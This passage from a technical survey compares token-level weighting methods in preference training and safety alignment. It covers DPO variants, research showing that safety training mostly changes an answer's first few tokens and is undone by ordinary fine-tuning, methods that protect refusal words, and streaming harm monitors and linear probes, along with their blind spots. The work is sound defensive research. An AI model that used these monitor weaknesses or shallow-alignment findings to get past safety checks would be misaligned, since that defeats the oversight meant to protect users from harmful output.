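Setting all the weights to 1 lowered the Llama figure to 74.9%, so most of the gain comes from the weights. Random weights gave only 21%, but that comparison is less informative than it looks. According to the paper, they lay between the clipping limits of −0.5 and 1.5, and if so, about a quarter were negative and trained the model in the wrong direction.

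The method also takes more compute than one would expect from the general argument for internal signals, because it needs two additional training runs. Liu and colleagues tried replacing the two models with one model under two prompts, one describing a harmless assistant and the other a harmful one. This version scored 75.9% with Llama and 80.1% with Mistral, close to ordinary DPO. It did better on answers the model itself had generated.

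Zhou and colleagues had used prompts for a similar purpose, with instructions to rewrite the answer to be better or worse. If a token has probability $a$ under the first instruction and $b$ under the second, its reward is

$$\sigma\Big(\log \frac{a}{b}\Big) - \frac12 = \frac{a}{a+b} - \frac12.$$

They keep DPO's loss for the whole answer and add these rewards as a weaker second term, because they expect the rewards to be noisy. The combination beat DPO by up to 3.8 and 4.4 points on two instruction-following tests.

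For the well-informed model, $a$ might be 0.02 for "8" and $b$ might be 0.38, which gives a reward of −0.45. But the misinformed model has learned "8" as the correct figure, so it might give the digit 0.96 when rewriting the answer to be better and 0.64 when rewriting it to be worse. The wrong dose would then earn a reward of +0.1. DPO's implicit reward avoids this because the preference labels add information the model lacks.

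### Attention

Most language models are transformers, which process each token by combining information from earlier tokens in proportion to numbers called attention weights. When a model has just judged an answer, these weights may show which tokens its judgment was based on. In 2024, Chan and colleagues used reward models' attention weights to turn a single score for a whole answer into rewards for its individual tokens, then used those rewards for training with PPO.

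*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gets the weights without a reward model. Its method, AttentionPO, shows the starting model both answers in a pair, without revealing which one people or an automatic judge preferred, and asks for a one-letter verdict, "A" or "B". It records the attention from that letter to every token of both answers, averaged over the heads (parallel attention units) in the model's last layer. It then repeats this with the answers in the opposite order and averages the results, because models may favour whichever answer comes first.

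The weights $a_t$ in each answer are rescaled to sum to 1. One correction is necessary first. Language models put a lot of attention on the first token whatever it is, 12.6% of an answer's total in one of the two models tested. AttentionPO resets the first token to the average weight. In the DPO loss, each token's implicit reward then becomes

$$|y|\,a_t\,\hat r(y_t),$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the answer. The multiplier $|y|\,a_t$ averages 1, and computing it takes two forward passes per training pair.

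The weights are very uneven. In one of the models, preferred answers averaged 357 tokens, and the heaviest token held about 9% of the weight on average, roughly 30 times an equal share. The tokens with the highest average weights include "Yes", "No", "True", "False" and the beginnings of negations such as "doesn't", which are plausible places for an answer to be right or wrong.

If the paracetamol answer has 30 tokens and the digit holds 12% of the attention, the digit's multiplier is $30 \times 0.12 = 3.6$. The misinformed model might wrongly prefer the 8 g answer because of the digit. Attention has no sign, so the digit would still get a high weight, and the preference label would supply the right direction. The signal fails if the verdict depends on something else, such as a friendlier opening. The digit might then hold only 2% of the attention and get a multiplier of 0.6, below that of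 an average token.

AttentionPO's results against DPO are mixed. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers with GPT-4's, AttentionPO raised the length-corrected win rate of Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model to 60.8%, compared with 49.0% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder requests, AttentionPO scored 52.1% and DPO 54.0%. The pattern reversed with a less fully trained version of the same model. AttentionPO scored 21.6% on AlpacaEval, slightly behind DPO's 22.9%, and 49.7% on Arena-Hard, far ahead of DPO's 38.5%.

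Huang and colleagues don't claim that attention explains the model's verdict, because earlier research had altered attention patterns without changing a model's predictions. They also tried asking the model to rate each part of an answer from 1 to 5. The model often failed to reproduce the text accurately, and only about 10,000 of 60,000 training pairs were usable. Even so, training on those ratings came within three points of training on attention weights on AlpacaEval and beat it by nine on Arena-Hard.

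### Confidence and gradients

A token's own probability is an even simpler signal. ConfPO builds on SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and scores an answer by the average log-probability of its tokens. Yoon and colleagues average over only the tokens that the model found less likely than usual:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad S = \{t : p_t \le \bar p\},$$

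where $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$ and $\bar p$ is the average of these probabilities over the answer. The rule applies to both answers in a pair, and the set $S$ changes as the model learns.

The reason for choosing unlikely tokens comes from the gradient. By the chain rule,

$$\|\nabla_\theta \log p_t\| = \frac{\|\nabla_\theta\, p_t\|}{p_t},$$

so a small probability in the denominator tends to make the gradient large. In their measurements, a few tokens had very large gradients, most had small ones, and low probability was a good guide to which were which. Computing each token's gradient separately would take far too long, while the probability is already available.

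In their illustration, a model has to sort some numbers in descending order and give the first. The tokens below the average include the wrong final answer, "1", and the first digit of "22", but not the second digit, which is easy to predict once the first is there.

Suppose the average probability in each paracetamol answer is 0.75. ConfPO would then select the rejected "8" in the well-informed model, where its probability is 0.10, and the preferred "4" in the misinformed model, where its probability is 0.03. It would leave out the other digit in each model, the "4" at 0.90 and the "8" at 0.97. Raising the probability of "4" also lowers that of "8", because the probabilities must sum to 1. ConfPO therefore acts on the mistake in both models, whereas selecting tokens by entropy would have skipped it in both. But ConfPO needs a preference pair that contains the correct digit. It also kept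 between 40% and 49% of tokens during training, so it would keep many harmless words such as "Well".

ConfPO beat SimPO on AlpacaEval with all four starting models, by 0.3 to 2.1 points after the correction for length. Training on the same number of randomly chosen tokens as ConfPO selects did worse than training on every token, which is good evidence that the choice of tokens matters. For one Mistral model, the scores were 23.3% with random tokens, 27.1% with all tokens and 28.9% with ConfPO. Some of that 1.8-point lead over all tokens may come from tuning, since ConfPO had its own settings and SimPO used those from its original paper.

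A large gradient shows that a token would change the model a lot, but not whether the change would be good. In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) look at the gradient's direction instead. They worry that penalising all of a rejected answer can suppress words and habits that the preferred answer also needs, because a rejected answer usually contains much that is right.

For each rejected token, GAW-PO takes the gradient $g_t^-$ that would make the token more likely. It compares this with two other gradients, one that would make the paired preferred answer more likely ($g^+_{\text{pair}}$) and the average of such gradients over the whole dataset ($g^+_{\text{all}}$). The comparison uses the dot product, which is positive when two gradients point in similar directions:

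$$s_t = \max\big(\langle g_t^-, g^+_{\text{pair}}\rangle,\; \langle g_t^-, g^+_{\text{all}}\rangle\big), \qquad w_t = \sigma\Big(\frac{-s_t}{\max_u |s_u|}\Big).$$

A high score means that penalising the token would undo some of what the model learns from the preferred answers, so the token gets a low weight. Tokens in preferred answers keep a weight of 1. Since the fraction inside $\sigma$ lies between −1 and 1, the weights for rejected tokens range from 0.27 to 0.73, so every rejected token receives a smaller penalty than under ordinary DPO.

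Dutulescu and colleagues show three examples in which large weights tend to fall where the rejected answer first departs from the preferred one. In one, the answer was supposed to contain only a data structure but also included code-formatting marks around it. The opening mark got a large weight, and the closing mark got a smaller one because it was a natural continuation once the opening mark was there. In another, the token "acid" had a low weight where the classification was correct and a high one where it was wrong. Three examples are too few to establish how common this pattern is.

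In the paracetamol pair, the method would probably give "8" a larger weight than the words around it, but not a very large one. Suppose both answers open with "Well", which has the largest score in the rejected answer, +0.75. In the well-informed model, "8" might score −0.9 against the preferred answer, which has "4" in the same place, and −0.1 against the dataset average, which has little to do with doses. The rule takes the larger score, −0.1. The weights are then $\sigma(-1) = 0.27$ for "Well" and $\sigma(0.13) = 0.53$ for "8". In the misinformed model, the gradient of "8" is about 30 times smaller because the model gives it a probability close to 1, and its weight falls to about 0.50. This suggests that GAW-PO works more by lowering the weight of shared words than by raising the weight of the error.

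The main comparison used a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model and 11 benchmarks. GAW-PO averaged 42.0%, TIS-DPO 41.3% and DPO 41.0%. But GAW-PO used a learning rate five times that of the other two, which could account for a gap this small.

A second experiment used the same learning rate for both GAW-PO and DPO and lowered $\beta$, which lets the policy move further from the reference model. DPO did best at about 0.02 and had lost almost all its ability at 0.002. GAW-PO kept improving and reached 47.8% at 0.002, above DPO's best result. Much of this stability comes from smaller penalties in general, since GAW-PO still reached 45.7% when every rejected token had the same weight of 0.489, and 44.5% with random weights of a similar average. Using gradients to set the weights therefore adds about two points over equal weights, and more than half of that gain comes from a single coding benchmark.

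Computing the weights took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run, even though Dutulescu and colleagues measured the gradients in far fewer parameters than the full model has. Later runs on the same data can reuse the weights.

### Weights that discount unreliable labels

All these methods trust the label that says which answer is better. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, assume instead that some labels are the wrong way round. If $\eta$ is the chance that a pair's label is wrong and $\delta_t$ is the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected tokens at position $t$, their analysis suggests the weight

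$$w_t \propto \exp\big(-\lambda\, \eta\, \|\nabla_\theta \delta_t\|\big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly to discount. A low weight here means "do not trust this", and not "this is unimportant". The tokens with the largest gradients, which ConfPO seeks out, are the ones that would do the most damage if the label were wrong.

Nobody knows $\eta$ for a given pair, so PORT substitutes a comparison of ranks. It ranks all the token probabilities in a batch. If $F^+_t$ and $F^-_t$ are the shares of tokens in the batch that rank below the preferred and the rejected token at position $t$, the weight is

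$$w_t = 1.5\, \exp\big(-0.3\,(F^-_t - F^+_t)\big).$$

When the model finds the rejected token much more likely than the preferred one, PORT treats the disagreement as a sign of a bad label. This comparison is a rough substitute for another quantity. Over 8,752 tokens, the correlation between the two was 0.45, so the substitute accounts for about a fifth of the variation. It also matches tokens by position, so if one answer has an extra word near the start, every later comparison pairs unrelated tokens.

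Zhu and colleagues tested PORT by deliberately flipping labels. With 30% of labels flipped, a judge model preferred the answers of a Llama 2 model trained with PORT 67.6% of the time, compared with 56.8% for DPO and 64.8% for the best rival. With a smaller Qwen3 model, PORT and that rival were nearly equal, at 53.6% and 53.8%. In a safety test, PORT's lead over DPO grew as more labels were flipped. With 20% flipped, 56% of PORT's answers were safe, compared with 45% of DPO's. With 40% flipped, the figures were 53% and 38%.

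In the well-informed model, "4" might rank above 60% of the tokens in the batch and "8" above 10%, which gives the digit's position a weight of $1.5\,e^{0.15} = 1.74$. In the misinformed model, "8" might rank above 70% and "4" above 5%, which gives $1.5\,e^{-0.195} = 1.23$. PORT would therefore give the correction about 30% less weight in the misinformed model, where it is most needed, than in the well-informed one. ConfPO would select that same "4" for training. If the label were wrong and the data preferred 8 g, PORT's lower weight would slow the well-informed model's move towards a dangerous dose, but the probabilities alone don't show whether the model or the label is wrong.

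## The view that stakes are set by the harm a passage could do

None of these signals measures harm. Entropy and probability describe the model's predictions, and an implicit reward reflects the preferences in its training data. All of them could be the same even if a paracetamol overdose were harmless. People who hold the fifth view therefore start with what would happen to someone who relied on the text.

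Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's answers about paracetamol give the wrong year for the drug's discovery 20% of the time and the wrong daily limit 1% of the time. The year is the more frequent error, and probably the one the model is less sure of. But if a wrong year costs the reader 1 unit and a wrong limit costs 10,000, the expected losses per answer are

$$0.20 \times 1 = 0.2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.01 \times 10{,}000 = 100,$$

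so the limit deserves 500 times the attention. A trainer can estimate the error rates by checking a sample of answers. The costs have to come from someone who knows what the drug does.

Correctness can't replace harm as the measure of stakes, because accurate text can also do harm. Instructions for making a weapon are more dangerous if they are correct, but then a person marking errors would find nothing to mark.

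Most of the work on this view comes from AI safety. Researchers pick a kind of harm, such as abuse or help with weapons, and look for the tokens connected with it. Some of those tokens contain the harmful content, while others determine whether the model goes on to write it. The two groups are often in different parts of the answer.

### Where safety training takes effect

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, asked which tokens this training changes. They took 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer already written, and compared a chat model with the base model it came from at every position $k$ of that answer:

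$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big].$$

For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the difference was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so safety training had mainly changed how an answer begins.

The beginning of an answer strongly influences the rest. Llama 2's chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues started the base models' answers with various refusal phrases, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2% and 16% for Llama 2, and from 85.4% to between 1% and 14% for Gemma. Judged by their effect on the text that follows, refusal phrases are therefore among the most important words in the output, although they could not hurt anyone themselves.

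Qi and colleagues think neither stage of training pushes the model to change more than the opening of its answers. People who write sample answers don't write ones that begin harmfully and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never writes the harmful continuation, so it receives no penalty there. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds that once the opening largely determines what follows, the probabilities at later positions have small gradients, so each update mainly changes the early tokens.

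The remedy is to train on the missing cases. If $h$ is a harmful answer to request $x$ and $r$ is a refusal, Qi and colleagues raise

$$\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k}),$$

where $k$ is 0 half of the time and otherwise a random number from 1 to 100. The model thus learns to return to a refusal after a bad start. They used 256 such examples, together with ordinary requests to preserve the model's normal behaviour. Afterwards the chat model differed from the base model much further into harmful answers, and its safety was more robust. Its win rate on a general test of helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

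*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar deepening from training in stages. Between tokens 20 and 100, the resulting models suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as models trained with standard DPO. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model first writes an assessment of the request and a decision, and the decision controls the answer that follows. The effect of training remains concentrated, but it moves to the tokens around the decision.

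None of this would catch the wrong dose, such as "8 g" in an answer about paracetamol. The question is legitimate and should be answered helpfully, so a model that refuses well at any point in a response can still make this error.

### Keeping the refusal words in place

Safety that depends on a few tokens is easy to lose when someone fine-tunes the model for another purpose. Training Llama 2's chat model to summarise conversations, with no harmful data at all, raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. Qi and colleagues reduced the damage by giving each token's gradient the weight

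$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\Big(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\Big),$$

where $\pi_{\text{chat}}$ is the model before fine-tuning. The weight starts at 1 and falls as training makes the token more likely. They set $\beta_t$ to 2 for the second to fifth tokens and to 0.1 after the fifth. If a token has become ten times as likely, its weight is 0.02 in the first case and 0.89 in the second, so the opening stops changing while the rest of the answer continues to adapt. The rate of harmful answers was then 3.2%, and the summaries scored 50.1 instead of 51.7.

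That method protects positions. PACT, which Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, introduced in March, protects particular words wherever they occur. To find them, the researchers had the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B answer harmful questions safely. For each token $v$ in the vocabulary, they averaged the gap between its probability under the chat model and under the base model, over all questions and positions:

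$$d(v) = \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[p_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) - p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})\big].$$

They kept the 50 tokens with the largest gaps. The top ten are "I", "'m", a comma, "or", "Such", "provide", "can", "cannot", "but" and "assistant", mostly parts of a polite refusal.

Raising the scores of these 50 tokens at every step of generation cut the share of harmful questions that received an unsafe answer from 33.5% to 0.5%. When the scores of 50 random tokens were raised instead, the share was 35.0%. Every question in the test was harmful, so the result doesn't show whether the same boost would also make the model refuse ordinary questions.

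During fine-tuning, PACT adds a penalty to the usual loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \frac{\lambda}{T}\sum_{t}\sum_{v \in S} q_t(v)\log\frac{q_t(v)}{p_t(v)}.$$

Here $S$ is the set of 50 tokens and $p_t$ gives their probabilities under the model being trained. The target $q_t$ comes from the original chat model and gives extra weight to tokens with a large $d(v)$. The penalty leaves the probabilities of other tokens largely free to change. A harmful training example can also affect the original model's predictions, so PACT partly replaces them with predictions that the original model makes without the user's prompt.

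The main tests used the Qwen model, fine-tuned on 5,000 examples, 500 of them harmful. The table shows the results, along with those from a run on clean data. The last two columns give the share of unsafe answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, 7.0% of the model's answers on HarmBench were unsafe.

| Task | Accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy, PACT | Unsafe, ordinary fine-tuning | Unsafe, PACT |
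|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 81.7% | 80.9% | 94.5% | 29.5% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 95.9% | 92.8% | 95.0% | 20.5% |
| News topics | 89.9% | 89.1% | 95.0% | 13.5% |
| News topics, no harmful examples | 90.9% | 88.6% | 8.0% | 6.0% |

PACT prevented most of the damage from harmful examples. With clean data there was little damage to prevent, and it lowered accuracy by 2.3 points.

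The choice of tokens explains less of this than the paper's title suggests. On news topics with harmful examples, a penalty on the whole vocabulary left 73.0% of answers unsafe. Limiting it to the 50 tokens lowered the figure to 69.0%, and weighting them by $d(v)$ lowered it to 51.5%. Adding the predictions made without the prompt produced the largest drop, to 10.5%. Wang and colleagues added the components in only one order, so these steps don't measure each component's separate effect.

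### Labelling harm word by word

A system that monitors output for harm needs to find the harmful content itself. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces FineHarm, a dataset for training such monitors that contains about 29,000 prompts and answers with a label on every word. Having people mark the harmful spans would have been hard at that scale, so the researchers looked for a rule that could label the words automatically.

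One candidate resembled PACT's method. It marked a token as harmful if its probability differed greatly between a safety-trained model and an uncensored version of the same model. Another had GPT-4o-mini delete words until the answer became harmless, and treated the deleted words as the harmful ones. After reading the results, Li and colleagues judged that neither gave reasonable labels. They chose a simpler procedure:

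1. A language model splits the answer into sentences and marks each one as harmful or harmless.
2. The researchers discard answers whose sentence labels contradict the label for the whole answer.
3. In each harmful sentence, they mark the nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and everything else as harmless.

In harmful answers to harmful prompts, this marked 46.0% of sentences and 32.8% of words. The marked words were spread roughly evenly through the answers, whereas Qi and colleagues found that the effect of safety training was concentrated at the start. Weighting tokens by how much safety training had changed them would therefore miss most of the harmful content.

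The labels are crude. If a model marked "Adults should take no more than 8 g a day" as harmful, the rule would label "Adults", "take", "g" and "day" but leave out "8", because a numeral isn't one of the three parts of speech. The labels are also yes-or-no, so a word in an insult counts as much as a word in instructions for making a poison. Li and colleagues acknowledge that grammar can't capture everything that makes a passage harmful.

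Their monitor is a small language model that reads each token as the main model writes it and estimates the probability that the token is harmful. In training, a second scorer judges the whole answer, and an extra loss term keeps the two consistent. If $c_{\text{all}}$ is the score for the answer and $c_{\max}$ the highest score of any token, the term is

$$-\log\big(1 - c_{\text{all}} + c_{\text{all}}\, c_{\max}\big),$$

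which is large when the answer looks harmful but no single token does. In use, the monitor stops the answer once $k$ tokens have passed a threshold. A judgement about consequences enters here, because the operator chooses $k$. Li and colleagues suggest a low value for a children's service and a higher one for customer support, where false alarms annoy people. Over the range they tested, a higher $k$ raised precision, the share of alarms that were justified, from about 0.84 to 0.98. It lowered recall, the share of harmful answers caught, from about 0.99 to 0.91.

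The 7-billion-parameter monitor scored 97.5% on F1, which combines precision and recall, after reading an average of 18% of a harmful answer. The same base model scored 78.6% when it was trained on whole answers and tested on partial ones. But on two datasets from other sources, the monitor scored 70% and 71%, and on one of them it detected 43% of the harmful texts.

These scores are for whole answers or texts, so they test the word labels only indirectly. A smaller monitor trained on labels that marked every word of a harmful answer as harmful reached 95.4%, compared with 97.9% for the grammar rule. Finer labels helped a little, but the comparison doesn't show that they marked the right words.

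Li and colleagues also used the monitor's scores as token weights in DPO, so that training penalised the most harmful words of a rejected answer most. GPT-4.1 rated the resulting model safer than one trained with ordinary DPO in six of eight categories of harm. On a ten-point scale, the safety score for emotional harm rose from 2.6 to 7.2, but the score for physical harm, the category closest to an overdose, fell from 5.7 to 3.9. The researchers call this experiment preliminary.

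### Judging a passage before it is complete

A monitor that reads a model's output as it is generated has to judge text whose meaning may depend on what comes next. "Adults should take no more than" is harmless, but either "4 g" or "8 g" could follow. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a system that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

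One part of the system is a linear probe. At each token, it takes a weighted sum of activations the main model has already computed and turns it into a score for harm. This takes very little compute. The researchers estimate that, for one open model, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

The training labels apply only to whole exchanges between a user and the model. Suppose two exchanges share an opening, but only one later becomes harmful. If every token were given the label of its exchange, training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout the opening, even though nothing in it is harmful.

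The researchers avoid this by changing the weights. Let $\bar z_t$ be the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens, where a positive score means harmful, and let $y$ be 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. The loss is

$$L = \sum_t w_t\, \mathrm{BCE}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{u} e^{\bar z_u/\tau}},$$

where BCE is the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions and $\tau$, set to 1, controls how sharply the weights concentrate. If the scores at four positions in a harmful exchange are −4, −4, −3 and 3, the last position gets 99.6% of the weight. The probe can call the opening harmless at almost no cost. In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts most of the weight on any confident false alarm, which suits a monitor that cuts off the answer at the first alarm.

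Cunningham and colleagues tested the averaging and the weights by training probes with neither change, with each alone, and with both. They set each probe's threshold to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations and ran the probes on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to elicit harmful answers. The probe with neither change let harmful answers through most often. Each change helped by itself, and the probe with both did best, letting harmful answers through in about 1.4% of the exchanges.

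But the weights come from the probe's own scores, so they aren't independent evidence of where the harm is. Suppose a harmful exchange contains two equally harmful passages, and the probe scores the first at +3 and the second at −3. The first gets about 400 times the weight of the second. The probe's larger error on the second offsets part of this difference, but if the weights stay fixed during the update, training still pushes the first score up about 20 times as hard, although it is already right.

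This neglect is limited because the weights in each exchange always sum to 1. If the probe scores both passages at −3, each gets half the weight and a strong push upwards. Missed harm therefore loses weight only when something else in the same exchange scores higher. That may be acceptable for the system's purpose, since one detected passage is enough to stop the answer. But if someone reused the weights to show a reviewer every dangerous passage, the reviewer would mostly see what the probe already recognised.

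The labels similarly depend on a written set of rules. In the probe experiments, they came from another classifier, which had learned from examples based on rules about weapons. Those rules don't cover a wrong dose limit for paracetamol. Anthropic judged the consequences when it decided which harms the rules should cover, before any system scored a token.

The best place to detect harm may be outside the harmful passage. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined models' internal activations for signs that the models recognised harmful text. These signs were much clearer at an inserted marker of the kind that opens the assistant's turn than at the words the model had just written. They also became clearer as the harmful text got longer.

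### Leaving risky tokens out of the loss

A high-stakes token doesn't always need a high training weight. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, give such tokens a weight of zero, or train against them. Developers usually filter toxic text out of pretraining data, but a model that has never seen any is worse at recognising it. The new method, SLUNG, keeps the text and changes the loss:

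$$L = -\sum_{i}\Big[\,l_i\, f(x_i) + (1-l_i)\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big],$$

where $l_i$ is 1 for a risky token and 0 for any other. In the masked version, $f$ is 0, so the model never practises writing the token. In the "unlikelihood" version, $f = \log(1 - p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}))$, which actively lowers the token's probability. In both, the risky text stays visible when the model predicts what follows.

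Suppose a web page reads, "Some people think 8 g a day is safe. That much can damage the liver." If a classifier marks the first sentence as risky, the model doesn't learn to write it. But the model has to use that sentence to predict the warning.

The researchers tested this on OLMo 1B, a small open model, during its last 4 billion tokens of pretraining. They replaced about 5% of the data with Reddit posts that had failed a toxicity filter, and an automatic classifier scored each sentence. A model trained normally on this mixture wrote the most toxic text. Models trained with either version of SLUNG wrote less toxic text and were also better at telling toxic comments from harmless ones.

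They masked doubtful sentences as well as clearly toxic ones, but used the unlikelihood loss only on the clearly toxic ones. Penalising doubtful sentences had slightly damaged the model, because many were normal text. Even with this restriction, the model trained with the unlikelihood loss became a little worse at predicting harmless Reddit posts. The weight therefore has to reflect both how reliable the label is and how serious the harm would be.

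Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, use the same kind of mask for a different purpose, which is to keep the model from acquiring dangerous knowledge at all. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. They worried that a model trained with masking alone might still learn from the masked tokens because it sees them, which is the effect SLUNG is designed to achieve. So they also tried replacing each flagged token with a placeholder.

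Filtering tokens preserved more of the models' ability on biology than filtering documents did, for the same loss of ability on medical text. When placeholders replaced the filtered tokens, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with 1/30 when whole documents were removed. The token-filtered model scored at about the level of chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

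Such a model would be a poor source of advice on paracetamol. The technique removes whatever the classifier flags, so someone still has to decide whether a kind of knowledge does more harm than good.

### Whether an agent's actions carry the stakes

Unlike a chatbot, whose answers can do harm only through someone who reads them, an agent can send a message, delete a file or place an order. Its actions are therefore an obvious place to look for the stakes, and they are a small part of what it writes. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separated models' reasoning from the commands they sent to their environment. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, commands made up 3.9% of a 3-billion-parameter model's tokens. Across four environments and several model sizes, the share ranged from 2.6% to 15.3%.

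To find out which tokens matter for training, the researchers had the model attempt each Sokoban puzzle several times and measured how much the reward varied. They also measured how uncertain a fixed copy of the model was at each token. Uncertainty over the action tokens correlated with the variation in reward at 0.54, while uncertainty over the reasoning tokens had almost no correlation with it.

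ActFocus gives each reasoning token a reduced weight $\alpha$ and each action token a weight of at least 1, with more for uncertain ones. With PPO, it beat equal weighting in every environment, at both model sizes tested in each. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the share of purchases that matched the request rose from 22.7% to 36.7% for the larger model. About half of that gain remained when all action tokens had the same weight.

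The reasoning still mattered. In WebShop, training eventually collapsed when $\alpha$ was 0, and 0.3 worked best. In Sokoban, 0.1 worked best. Even at that setting, there are so many reasoning tokens that they hold about 70% of the total weight, before the extra weight for uncertainty.

These results measure task success, and the correlation is with uncertainty about that success, so neither measures harm. A wrong move in Sokoban loses a game, and WebShop's reward is the same whether the agent buys the wrong shampoo or the wrong medicine.

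Suppose a pharmacy's agent takes three actions. It searches a catalogue, orders two packs of paracetamol and sends a patient a message that says "no more than 8 g a day". The agent can repeat the search, and the pharmacy can probably return the packs, but the patient may act on the message before anyone notices the mistake. ActFocus would give the "8" little more than the minimum weight for an action token if the model was confident of it. By separating actions from reasoning, a reviewer can see where the agent can affect the world, but they still need to know what each action could do to choose which to check first.

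## Whether people agree on which spans count

Anyone who trains a model on marked spans, or shows them to a reviewer, assumes that another competent reader would have marked roughly the same words. The workers who labelled types of error for Wu and colleagues seldom marked roughly the same words as each other. Later studies, mostly of translations and of false statements in generated text, have measured how much annotators disagree.

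### How to measure agreement

Two people who mark error spans can disagree on whether there is an error, where it begins and ends, what type it is and how serious it is, whereas two people who score a whole answer can differ only in the number. Annotators can also mark different spans and still reach the same score. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a common scheme for judging translations, deducts 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor error. If one annotator marks a single major error and another marks five minor errors elsewhere in the same translation, both deduct 5 points.

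The usual measure compares the characters that two people marked. If these are the sets $A$ and $B$, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

where IoU stands for intersection over union. A looser version of F1 treats two spans as a match if they share even one character, and a stricter one requires identical boundaries. Suppose one annotator marks only the "8" in "Adults should take no more than 8 g a day". Agreement with a second annotator depends heavily on the measure:

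| Second annotator marks | Any overlap | Character F1 | IoU | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "8" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "8 g" | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |
| The whole sentence | 1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 |

In every row, both annotators noticed the same mistake. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) uses a version of character F1 that gives half credit for a character that both annotators marked but rated differently in severity.

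None of these measures allows for agreement by luck. Cohen's kappa does. If $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Suppose two people each mark two tokens in a 100-token answer, with no token in common. They still agree on 96% of the tokens, because both left most of them unmarked. Chance would give 96.08% agreement, so kappa is −0.02. If they share one of their two tokens, kappa rises to 0.49.

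Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, note that kappa requires a fixed list of items to label, whereas people marking spans create their own items. Treating each token as an item avoids this problem, but then a span that narrowly misses the other annotator's is penalized as much as one at the other end of the text. They instead use the gamma measure, which pairs up the two annotators' spans as well as possible and adds up how much the pairs differ in position and type. Gamma is 1 for a perfect match, about 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement worse than chance. It is undefined when one person marks nothing, so they score those texts as $1/(1+n)$, where $n$ is the number of spans the other person marked. If one pharmacist finds two errors in an answer and another finds none, the score is 1/3.

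### How much people agree

Translation has the longest record of this kind of work. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, October 2026) compared repeated annotations of the same translations. One set had three rounds of MQM annotation by different people for two language pairs. Another covered 14 pairs under a simpler scheme, in which annotators mark each error as major or minor and then score the whole translation themselves.

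| F1 between human annotators | MQM, 2 language pairs | Simpler scheme, 14 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Any overlap | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Character overlap | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Overlap, both call it major | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Overlap, both call it minor | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Something missing from the translation | 0.36 | 0.20 |

The highest figure, 0.51, comes from the most lenient measure, which counts spans as matching if they share even one character. Scores for whole translations weren't reliable either. For most language pairs, agreement on them fell below the level researchers usually require before drawing even tentative conclusions.

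*LQM* (2026) tests another set of translation error categories, with two people annotating each of 377 translations. F1 was 0.82 when any overlap counted as a match, 0.76 when measured by character, and 0.44 when the boundaries had to match exactly. It fell to 0.39 when the detailed error type and severity also had to match. Among spans that overlapped, kappa was 0.68 for the broad category of error and 0.43 for severity. The annotators usually found errors in the same places but agreed less on how severe they were. The overlap is much higher than in Almaghout's data, but the texts, guidelines and annotators were different, and many of Almaghout's texts ran to several paragraphs, which leaves more room to disagree.

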